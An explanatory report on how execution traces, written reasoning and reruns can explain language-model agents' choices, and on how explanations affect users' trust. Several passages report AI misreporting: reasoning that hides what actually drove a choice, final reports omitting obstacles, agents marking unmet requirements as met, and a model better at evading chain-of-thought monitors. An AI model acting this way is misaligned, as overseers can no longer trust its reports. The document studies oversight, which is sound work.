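Even a faithful answer of this kind can lack detail. The label "safety" doesn't show whether the robot predicted that it would wake the dog, run over its tail or get bitten. The estimate may also be wrong, perhaps because the robot once bumped into a dog in training and has avoided dogs ever since. The table would still correctly show why it went around, but an engineer would have to look at how the robot was trained to find out why it predicted a safety penalty of 5.

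## Can a language-model agent's trace show why it acted?

In a language-model agent, the learned policy is a large language model, whose inputs and outputs are text. The agent's trace therefore contains a lot of readable text, some of which already looks like an explanation.

Suppose Maria asks a language-model agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday that arrives before noon, costs under €200 and is refundable. The company that runs the agent has told it to prefer partner airlines. The agent finds a 7:15 flight for €152 and a partner airline's 9:40 flight for €140. It writes "the 7:15 costs €12 more" and books the 9:40. Maria likes to arrive early, so she asks why it didn't book the 7:15.

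### What the trace contains

| Type of record | In Maria's case |
|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Prefer partner airlines |
| User's messages | Her request and its conditions |
| Descriptions of available tools | One tool searches for flights and another books them |
| Tool calls | A search for Friday flights to Lisbon, then a booking for the 9:40 |
| Tool results | A list of times, prices and airlines, then a confirmation |
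| Written reasoning | A remark that the 7:15 costs €12 more |
| Final reply | A message that the agent has booked the 9:40 |

Real systems often record less than this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, 16 of them mainly about how to record a run. Most of the systems in those 16 studies keep the inputs, outputs, timings and context of each operation. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that allowed an action. Wang and colleagues explain that a logger can observe a tool call directly but can record reasoning only if the model writes it out.

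They also find that systems record what happens inside one agent more consistently than what passes between agents. If Maria's agent had handed the booking to a second agent, the trace might record in detail what happened inside each agent but not what the first told the second.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording, for each tool call, the chosen tool, the description of the arguments it accepts, the values the agent supplied, the result, and the later steps that used the result. Many logs lack that last item, so an engineer can see that the search returned a price of €152 but has to guess which later steps depended on it.

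Many logging tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software. It represents each operation as a span, which has an identifier, a start and end time, and a link to the span that contains it. The span for Maria's request might contain a span for each model call and each tool call. OpenInference and OpenLLMetry adapt the standard to language-model applications. But Wang and colleagues warn that records in the same format may not mean the same thing. For example, one framework might log a repeated search as a new tool call, while another logs it as part of the original call.

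Most loggers are built into the agent's own software. AgentSight observes the agent from outside, by monitoring the computer's encrypted connections and operating system. It can detect effects that the agent's software doesn't report, but someone then has to connect those effects to the agent's decisions.

Even a complete trace of this kind doesn't list the options the model considered or record a test that ruled one out. Unlike a BDI agent, a language model generates its action piece by piece and need not run a separate test on the 7:15 flight, so there may be no result to record. An engineer can see that the 7:15 was in the search results and that the booking tool would have accepted it, but not how close the agent came to choosing it.

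Some software, such as the surveyed system Watson, reconstructs possible reasoning afterwards from an agent's inputs and outputs. A log that includes these reconstructions should label them as inferences, even if they seem plausible.

### Why written reasoning is not enough

The remark about the €12 seems to answer Maria's question. Many models write out such reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It can influence the action, because a model generates each new word partly from the words before it. But the model's input also includes the operator's instructions and the search results, which can influence the action without appearing in the reasoning. If the instruction about partner airlines determined the choice, the remark is true but doesn't faithfully explain it.

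Researchers often test for such omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with six kinds of hint. The average rate at which hints changed answers ranged from 20.2 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

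*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. It checked the model's reasoning and final answer separately.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answer omitted the hint in two thirds of cases, so a log that kept only answers would usually not show its influence. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88 percent of cases, but the study counted keywords that referred to the hint, so this figure may include cases where the model mentioned the hint without stating that it relied on it. Maria's agent could note that the 9:40 flight belongs to a partner airline and still give the price as its reason.

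*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a much lower rate, with reasoning models disclosing their reliance on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. The gap shows how much the result depends on what counts as disclosure. Because the two studies used different models as well as different measures, it isn't evidence that models have become more open.

Unfaithful reasoning may also be most common where an explanation would be most useful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. It found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. A model is probably uncertain when choosing between two similar flights, and checking that the agent booked a suitable flight wouldn't show whether its stated reason was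 the real one.

### What written reasoning can still reveal

Hints are a hard test, because a model can follow one without reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. For instance, a model may have to write down intermediate times to work out whether Maria can make a connection across two time zones, and an error in one would then carry through to the booking. But the paper also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

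A trace doesn't show whether the model's output depended on the reasoning it contains. One way to test this is to insert an error into the reasoning and see whether the model's continuation follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses this test and finds that the task's difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) looked for where an agent's actions stop matching its reasoning. Its agents played simulated poker, in which the researchers could calculate a reference action for every decision. They checked separately whether an agent's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched that decision.

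The agents nearly always carried out their decisions. When they put each decision inside a marked tag, Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its decision 0.7 percent of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4 percent. When software had to extract the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent rate rose to between 22 and 26 percent, mostly because the software misread the text. Comparing an agent's words with its actions is therefore more reliable when the agent states each decision in a fixed format.

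The link between reasoning and decision was weaker. Haiku misapplied its own stated rule in 13.9 percent of decisions, and 99.5 percent of these errors were on the cautious side. When the researchers told it to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate fell to 6.8 percent. An unstated tendency towards caution seems to have affected its decisions. The researchers could detect this tendency only by comparing many decisions with a known standard, because no single trace would have shown it.

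This evidence supports using written reasoning to identify possible causes. An engineer who reads "the 7:15 costs €12 more" learns that the price was in the model's working text and might have affected its choice, which is a good reason to test whether it did.

Engineers may also have less reasoning to read. The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the next version was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

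An agent's final report can be incomplete too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The trace should contain the tool's error message even if the agent leaves the problem out of its report.

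### Comparing what the agent did with the evidence it had

An explanation can avoid relying on the agent's stated reasons. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, compare each action with the evidence available to the agent at that moment. Their method has five stages:

1. **Put the trace into a standard form.** Software divides the run into steps and separates what the agent sent to a tool from what the tool returned.
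2. **Split the goal into requirements.** A language model breaks the request into conditions that someone could check one at a time. One of Maria's is that the ticket must be refundable.
3. **Look for commitments and evidence.** At each step, a language model judges from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating each requirement as met. It also looks for evidence that the requirement is met, and must point to the place in the trace that supports each judgement.
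4. **Check the references and assign labels.** Ordinary code discards any judgement whose reference is missing or of the wrong kind. It then labels each requirement according to fixed rules.
5. **Write the account.** A language model turns the resulting report into prose and may use only what the report contains.

The method divides evidence into two kinds. Internal evidence comes from the agent, for example from its reasoning or from what it typed into a tool. External evidence comes from outside, mainly from tool results. The label for requirement r at step t is

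γₜ(r) = f(βₜ(r), εₜⁱⁿᵗ(r), εₜᵉˣᵗ(r))

where β records whether the agent acts as if the requirement is met, and the two ε terms record whether there is internal and external evidence for it. Each can be yes or no, which gives eight combinations. The table applies them to the requirement that Maria's ticket be refundable.

| Acts as if met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
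|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | It notes that the ticket is refundable, the fare rules confirm this, and it books. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | It writes that the ticket is refundable and books without checking. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | The fare rules allow refunds, and it books without commenting on them. |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | It has found nothing about refunds and keeps looking. |
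| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | It has found nothing about refunds but books anyway. |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | It writes that the ticket is refundable, then looks up the fare rules. |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | The fare rules allow refunds, but it searches for them again. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | It has noted and confirmed that refunds are allowed but keeps searching. |

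Vineis and colleagues count the first four combinations as consistent and the last four as mismatches. In the original story, the search results listed only times, prices and airlines, and the agent wrote nothing about refunds. The label is therefore "ungrounded", and Maria would learn from the account that the agent booked the ticket without evidence that it was refundable. She would probably want to know this, although she didn't ask.

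The labels show whether an action fits the evidence in the trace, not whether the agent behaved well. If the agent wrongly recalls that the airline gives refunds, booking at once counts as consistent and checking the fare rules first counts as a mismatch, even though checking is sensible.

They also don't show whether the agent used the evidence. Both flights met Maria's limits on price and arrival time, and the search results confirmed this. The account can therefore show that the 9:40 was an acceptable choice, but the account would be much the same whether the agent chose that flight for its price or its airline.

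### How well these accounts performed

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces of agents that used tools to answer questions. For 32 of the traces, a person worked through the record and wrote a reference report. The researchers scored each generated report by the share of the reference entries it got right, and counted an entry as wrong if any part of it was wrong.

The method's reports scored 0.816 on average. When the same language model filled in the whole report in one attempt, the average was 0.061, and 74 percent of those reports scored zero. The strict scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a report with many small mistakes can score zero. Still, the result suggests that checking each reference separately matters a great deal, at least for the small model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

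The quality of the trace probably also matters. The method scored 0.904 and 0.842 on two agents whose traces included their tool calls, but 0.644 on a public collection of traces that mostly contained internal reasoning without explicit tool calls. However, only eight of the traces in that collection had reference reports, and they came from a different agent.

People and an AI judge then rated three kinds of prose account: those from the full method, those written from the model's one-attempt report, and those the model wrote directly from the trace. The table shows the percentage of positive ratings, with people's before the slash and the AI judge's after it.

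| Criterion | Full method | From the one-attempt report | Directly from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the trace | 100 / 97 | 87 / 48 | 48 / 26 |
| Complete | 94 / 94 | 48 / 71 | 70 / 100 |
| Well written | 94 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 57 / 48 |
| Good overall | 97 / 91 | 55 / 68 | 22 / 83 |

To judge faithfulness, people compared the account with the original trace, while the AI judge compared it with the method's own report. The people's ratings clearly favour the full method, but they cover only 12 questions and at most 32 accounts of each kind. Including three additional direct accounts raises the share that people rated good overall from 22 to 31 percent.

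The AI judge also compared far more accounts. It rated the full method's account better overall in 206 of 416 pairs, the two accounts equal in 209, and the direct account better in one. These figures deserve less weight because the judge was a poor substitute for people on this criterion. It gave a good overall rating to 83 percent of direct accounts and identified only 11 of the 33 accounts that people had rated poor.

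The judge did better when it had the method's report to compare against. It caught 14 of the 16 accounts that people considered unfaithful, but it also rejected about 20 that they accepted. Used this way, the judge could help decide which accounts a person should check.

Many traces were also too long for the simple approach. Even with up to 20 attempts, the model produced no direct account for 99 of the 548 traces, while the full method never failed.

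### Four questions about one action

The account from Vineis and colleagues covers the whole run, but someone checking an agent often has a narrower question. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that different parts of one action can have different origins. In their example, a customer-service agent cancels a flight reservation because of a company policy and the customer's confirmation, but it got the reservation number from the customer's first message.

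Their system therefore takes a question along with the action. It looks for the source, which is the earlier step that first supplied what the question is about, and for the steps that carried this information forward. They tested four kinds of question. The last two columns show how often their system and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tested, found the right source.

| Question | Example | Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
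|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule led the agent to book a partner airline? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Source of a parameter | Where did it get the passport number it entered? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Spread of a failure | Which earlier error led it to book the wrong date? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Origin of unsafe behaviour | Which text led it to send the passport number to a stranger? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
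| All four | | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The system uses small open-weight models to analyse the trace, so it doesn't need access to the model that controlled the agent. From the question, it constructs an alternative action that lacks the feature in question. For the passport number, this would be going ahead without committing to that number. It presents the real action and the alternative to a small model as a choice, and calculates how much a slight change to each earlier word would shift that model's preference. The score for word i is

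wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / τ)

where aᵢ is the size of that shift, Rᵢ measures how closely the word's meaning matches the question, and τ sets how much the match counts. The system adds up the scores within each step, with an adjustment for length, and ranks the steps. Three small models do this separately. If they disagree about the top step, another model picks from their leading candidates.

The real action and the alternative work much like a fact and a foil, and the question affects how the sources are ranked. Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 runs by keeping the action fixed and changing only the question. They scored each ranking 1 if the right source came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. The average score was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague question about the source of the action, and 0.36 with a question about something else.

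The system was weakest on questions about parameters. In 73 percent of its errors on these questions, it chose a step that repeated the information instead of the one that introduced it. In one case, an agent found a customer's ZIP code in an old order and used it twice, and the system named the first use as the source of the second. Such errors matter in an audit because the step that introduced a value is where an auditor can check whether it was right.

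The right source isn't always obvious to people either. GPT-5.6 drafted answers to the benchmark's 1,396 questions, and people checked them. For 17.6 percent of the answers, at least one reviewer flagged that another source was also plausible. Leaving those questions out did not change which system came first overall.

Liu and colleagues state that their system traces an action's basis in the visible record, not its causes inside the acting model. They found that, on runs controlled by Qwen3.5-9B, some smaller models ranked the sources better than Qwen3.5-9B did, although the smaller models would often have acted differently. The ranking therefore seems to show which earlier text is relevant to the action, which may not be the text that influenced the agent.

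None of the four questions is a why-not-question. Maria could find the instruction about partner airlines by asking the policy question, but she couldn't learn from the answer whether the agent would have booked the 7:15 without that instruction.

### Testing "why not?" by running the agent again

An engineer can test whether an instruction affected what the agent did by changing the instruction and running the agent again. Wang and colleagues describe several tools, built mainly for finding faults, that support this. AGDebugger returns to a saved point and lets a programmer edit a message before the agents continue. DoVer changes a suspect message, instruction or plan and reruns the steps that follow. SymTrace keeps everything before the change as it was.

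For Maria's question, the engineer would start each rerun from the step saved just after the search results arrived. Starting later would leave the remark about the €12 in the model's input, which could push the model towards the 9:40 again. The engineer can also stop each rerun when the agent calls the booking tool, before the call runs, because the call already shows the agent's choice and running it would buy another ticket.

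The engineer first reruns the agent with nothing changed. This is necessary because language models usually pick each word partly at random. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of one agent that received identical prompts and reached the same correct answer by different routes. The engineer then makes the two prices equal, restores them, and removes the instruction about partner airlines. Here are invented results from ten reruns under each condition:

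| What the engineer changed | Booked the 7:15 | Booked the 9:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 |
| Made both tickets cost €140 | 3 | 7 |
| Removed the instruction to prefer partner airlines | 8 | 2 |

*Position* (2026) describes this kind of check on written reasoning: changing the factor that the reasoning gave as decisive and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The agent gave price as its reason, but making the prices equal hardly affected its choice. Removing the instruction it hadn't mentioned raised the share of 7:15 bookings from 20 to 80 percent. The best answer for Maria is therefore that the agent probably passed over the 7:15 because its operator had told it to prefer partner airlines.

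### What limits the conclusion

Ten reruns per condition can detect only large effects. If the instruction made no difference, a gap as large as 2 versus 8 would appear about 2 percent of the time, so the instruction probably did matter. The size of its effect is much less certain, with a standard 95 percent interval of 16 to 80 percentage points.

The result for price is even less conclusive. The change from 2 runs in ten to 3 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 26 percentage points to a rise of about 44. To reliably detect a real increase from 20 to 30 percent, the engineer would need nearly 300 reruns per condition. A single rerun would be almost useless, since the agent booked the 7:15 in two of the ten runs with nothing changed.

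Reruns also measure only how often the agent books the 9:40 with and without the instruction, not whether the instruction changed Maria's booking. If the rates in the table are exact, the agent would book the 9:40 in 80 of 100 runs with the instruction and in 20 of 100 without it. At most 20 of those 80 bookings would have happened anyway, so at least 60 depended on the instruction. The chance that Maria's booking depended on it is therefore at least 60 in 80, or 75 percent.

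Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. If the lower price and the instruction were each enough to make the agent choose the 9:40, removing only one would not change its choice, as with the cleaning robot's backup plan. The engineer would have to remove both at once. An edit can also introduce a contradiction. If the engineer made the prices equal in the search results but an earlier message still mentioned a €12 difference, the agent might respond to the contradiction.

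Tools may return different results between the original run and the test. By Monday, the 7:15 may have sold out or doubled in price, so the engineer should replay the saved search results instead of searching again. But if the agent does something it didn't do in the original run, such as checking the refund rules for the 7:15, there is no saved result to return. The engineer must then use the live tool, which may have changed, or a simulated one, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues also list irreversible actions and cost among the obstacles to rerunning agents.

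The provider may also update the model before the test. Suppose the new version books the 7:15 in seven of ten runs with the instruction and eight of ten without it. The engineer might conclude that the instruction hardly matters, although it may have decided Maria's booking under the old version. Comparing the original booking with reruns on the new version would be worse, because the update alone could explain any difference. Running both conditions on the same version avoids that mistake, but the result applies only to that version. The engineer can test the version that made Maria's booking only if the log identifies it and the provider still offers it.

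## Do explanations help people understand an agent and trust it appropriately?

Suppose Maria's agent tells her that it probably passed over the 7:15 flight because its operator prefers partner airlines. Researchers could judge this answer in four ways, and it might do well on one and badly on another.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | A good result in Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
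| Understanding | Test whether people can predict or explain what the agent does | She predicts that it will favour partner airlines again. |
| Preference | Ask which of several explanations people like best | She prefers this answer to a list of ten reasons. |
| Trust | Ask people to rate statements such as "I trust the autonomous system" | She gives the agent 6 out of 7. |
| Appropriate trust | Compare what people accept with what was correct | She approves the good bookings and stops the bad ones. |

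The answer about partner airlines would improve Maria's understanding, but it might lower her trust, because it shows that the agent doesn't always put her first. Higher trust is a success only if the agent deserves it. Suppose the agent proposes 100 bookings, 80 of them good. Without explanations, Maria approves 60 of the good bookings and 10 of the 20 bad ones. With persuasive explanations, she approves 76 good and 19 bad. Her trust has risen sharply, but she can no longer tell good bookings from bad. With informative explanations, she might approve 72 good and only 4 bad. The persuasive explanations would probably still score higher in a survey that asked only how much she trusted the agent.

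Trust also differs from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. Maria may distrust the agent and still approve a booking because she is in a hurry. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect outputs or handing over decisions inappropriately. Researchers can detect over-reliance only if a study includes cases where the agent is wrong, and many studies of explanations don't.

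### Testing what people understood

In a controlled experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), more than 200 participants saw examples of how a context-aware system behaved, along with explanations the system generated automatically. Different groups saw different types of explanation, and everyone then took a test on how the system worked. People who saw "why" explanations understood the system better and reported stronger feelings of trust. People who saw "why not" explanations performed adequately but understood less.

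The test may not have suited why-not answers, so this result may be weaker evidence against them than it looks. Suppose a cleaning robot mops only when the room is empty, the floor is dirty and the battery is above 30 percent. When it mops, a "why" answer can give all three conditions, which is the whole rule, but when it doesn't mop, a "why not" answer may give only the condition that failed, such as the battery. To work out the same rule from why-not answers, an observer would have to see several failures, each with a different cause, and turn each negative statement into a positive one.

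The participants also received the explanations whether or not they had expected the system to do something else. A why-not answer is most useful to someone who has a specific expectation and wants to know where it went wrong, like the Alice programmers with their Pac-Man bugs. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving new users "why" explanations while they learn how a system works, but weaker evidence about how to answer someone who has just asked "why not?"

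A study of driverless cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, fits this interpretation. People who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people who received ordinary "why" explanations. Accountability depends on what the car could have done differently, which may be why the contrastive explanations helped there even though they did not significantly improve understanding of the car.

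### Which explanations people like

Studies of BDI agents have mostly examined which explanations people prefer. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues compared three simple ways to explain the actions of an agent that cooks pancakes. One explained each action by the goal directly above it, one by the belief that made it possible, and one by the next goal or action it led to. Thirty people, ten for each method, rated how useful and natural the explanations of 11 actions were.

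Explanations that gave the goal above the action were slightly better on average, but the best method depended on the action. For three of the actions, for example, people preferred to hear what came next. Participants also built their own explanations from the agent's goals, beliefs and actions, and Broekens and colleagues concluded from these that explaining any action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. With only ten people per method, the study can't settle which explanation suits which action, but it casts doubt on using one method for every action.

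Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people to imagine that a phone assistant called SAM had bought them a bus ticket home, although they usually walked or cycled. Each participant rated and ranked five explanations. They combined four kinds of element:

- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, but money was.
- **A valuing:** the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
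- **A desire:** SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.
- **A link:** the user needed a ticket to go by bus.

People ranked the explanation that gave beliefs and a valuing first. The explanation with all four elements (beliefs, a valuing, a desire and a link) tied for second with the one that gave only a valuing. Explanations that gave only beliefs, or beliefs and a desire, came last. In the statistical model, including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for a desire. Including a link cut the odds by about two thirds, but only the longest explanation had one, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

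Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that earlier work was wrong to limit explanations to a single element. The favourite explanation in their study had more than one, but the type of element seems to have mattered more than the number. The valuing alone did as well as the complete explanation, and adding a desire to the beliefs made no significant difference. The valuing also mentioned the shorter journey, so a bare preference might not do as well.

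Participants judged, for instance, whether they could imagine a human giving the explanation, so these ratings show how plausible it is but not whether it is faithful.

### Full answers, contrastive answers and no answer

In a 2026 study, Winikoff examined which explanations people prefer and how explanations affect their trust. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue, each describing the situation and what the system did. One group then saw a full explanation, another saw a contrastive one, and a third saw none.

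For example, the robot had put its ingredients in a bowl and, having no mixer, mixed them by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes, and had no mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer.

Of the 161 respondents, Winikoff excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent, leaving 104, or about 35 per group. At the end, all 104 compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario. In the table, p is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

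| What the system did | Explanation people preferred | Significant differences in belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive (p = 0.002) | Higher with contrastive than full (p = 0.005) |
| Robot mixed them by hand | Contrastive (p < 0.001) | Higher with contrastive than full (p = 0.040) |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | Full (p = 0.004) | Lower with full than none (p = 0.010) |
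| Drone flew towards a charging station | Full (p < 0.001) | Lower with full than none (p = 0.012) |
| Drone handed over supplies | No significant preference | None |
| Drone flew towards the depot | No significant preference; opinions split | None |

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and p = 0.042 for the drone). The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting medians for the group that received full explanations. Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

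Contrastive explanations did not get significantly better ratings for quality or level of detail. People who saw them reported understanding the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). Six independent tests would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time even if the explanations made no difference. People also rated their own understanding instead of taking a test, so the study provides very little evidence that either type of explanation helped them understand.

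### Why explanations did not raise trust

Winikoff suggests that full explanations may have been too long or complex, but the results don't fit this very well. Full explanations lowered belief in the system's correctness in the spatula and charging station scenarios, where they had only four reasons each. The two longest, with seven reasons each, had no significant effect. People also preferred the full explanation in both scenarios where it lowered belief, and they were no more likely to complain about the amount of detail.

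A more likely problem is that the explanations told participants little they didn't already know. All of them, including the group that saw no explanation, had just read that the robot had no mixer or that the drone's battery was low. Winikoff cites a similar result from Kaptein and colleagues, who studied an app for children with diabetes. Participants who received explanations were less likely to follow the app's recommendations, and the researchers speculated that the explanations told participants things they already knew. An explanation could help much more when an owner comes home to a dirty kitchen and doesn't know what the robot believed at nine o'clock.

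The scenarios also gave people little reason to distrust the systems, since all six actions were meant to be sensible and participants had nothing at stake. Winikoff reasonably treats higher trust as a good outcome because the systems were trustworthy. But this means the study could not detect one of the main benefits of explanations, helping people notice when a system is wrong.

Some of the doubt may have been justified. In the charging scenario, even the full explanation did not mention the rescuer whom the drone had agreed to guide. In the last two scenarios, the drone's task was to deliver supplies, but both full explanations included "I have a task to guide the first responder." A careful reader might well have trusted the drone less after noticing this apparent mistake. The contrastive explanations left out this reason for doubt, which may account for part of their advantage for the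 drone.

The exclusions also make the comparison less certain. Winikoff removed 27 people for giving inconsistent answers about trust, which was the main outcome. If one type of explanation made people's trust vary more between scenarios, the exclusions could have removed different kinds of people from that group than from the others.

The study still supports choosing a short, relevant explanation over a full list of reasons when the system has acted well. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, since most of these explanations had little to add. People's trust also partly reflects their general trust in technology, which correlated at 0.52 with trust in the robot and 0.38 with trust in the drone, close to the 0.46 that Winikoff and Sidorenko found for SAM.

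### When the answer is wrong

Experiments have tested how people respond to language models' explanations for wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and responses from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether the response included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, but did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it.

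Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources did better, increasing reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reducing reliance on wrong ones. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. So at least some participants were reading the explanations critically and reacting to signs of error, but a wrong answer often comes with a consistent explanation.

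Explanations and sources also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. This could be a problem for the systems described earlier that give a short first answer and let the user ask for more, because if the first answer sounds complete, the user may never ask the question that would reveal the fault.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not easily check a model's answers. They showed high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

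| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

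Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People who saw the reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four percentage points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

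The same caution applies to the two-sided arguments, which Palod and colleagues recommend. They were the only explanations that came with a clear rise in accepted right answers and a clear fall in accepted wrong ones, but each change was only about seven points. The idea is promising and deserves a larger test. Like contrastive explanations, two-sided arguments make people consider an alternative.

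More worryingly, the explanations that people most often said helped them understand how the AI reached its answer had the least connection with that process. Participants rated one-sided arguments as helpful 83 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the model's own reasoning. But a different model, which had no part in producing the answer, wrote those arguments afterwards.

When people found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers as right, and 56 percent of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36 percent of the answers, and 67 percent of their judgements were correct. Some people may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer, but whatever the reason, a high helpfulness rating didn't indicate that someone had judged the answer well.

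### Checking an agent's work

An agent's run is harder to check than a single answer because a mistake may be hidden in one of many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent could not find the price for a young person and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, although the trace was available to them.

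In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the list. Each design came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who missed an error often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can easily contain an error such as a wrong price.

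Participants also asked to see the options the agent had passed over, the sources it had not checked and the information it had failed to find. One participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other designs conveyed unjustified confidence. People checking agents may therefore need answers to why-not-questions even when they don't know enough about the run to ask them.

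For the third study, the researchers added the list, highlights and links to the original trace. Participants found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy barely changed, from 73 to 77 percent. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, but an explanation that makes people surer of their mistakes could be worse than none. The researchers suspect that confidence rose because of the green check marks beside the requirements, some of which the agent had wrongly reported as met.

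Other studies of language-model agents suggest the same. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Plans that merely seemed plausible could easily lead them to misplace their trust. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), most participants relied mainly on the agent's stated reasoning. One participant, who had not turned on previews of the agent's actions, did not notice that it had added four croissants to the cart.

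### Feeling careful and being careful

People may not know when they have checked too little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed a set of automatic checks, and some passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

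Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Asking people how much they trust a piece of work is therefore a poor way to find out whether their trust is justified.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

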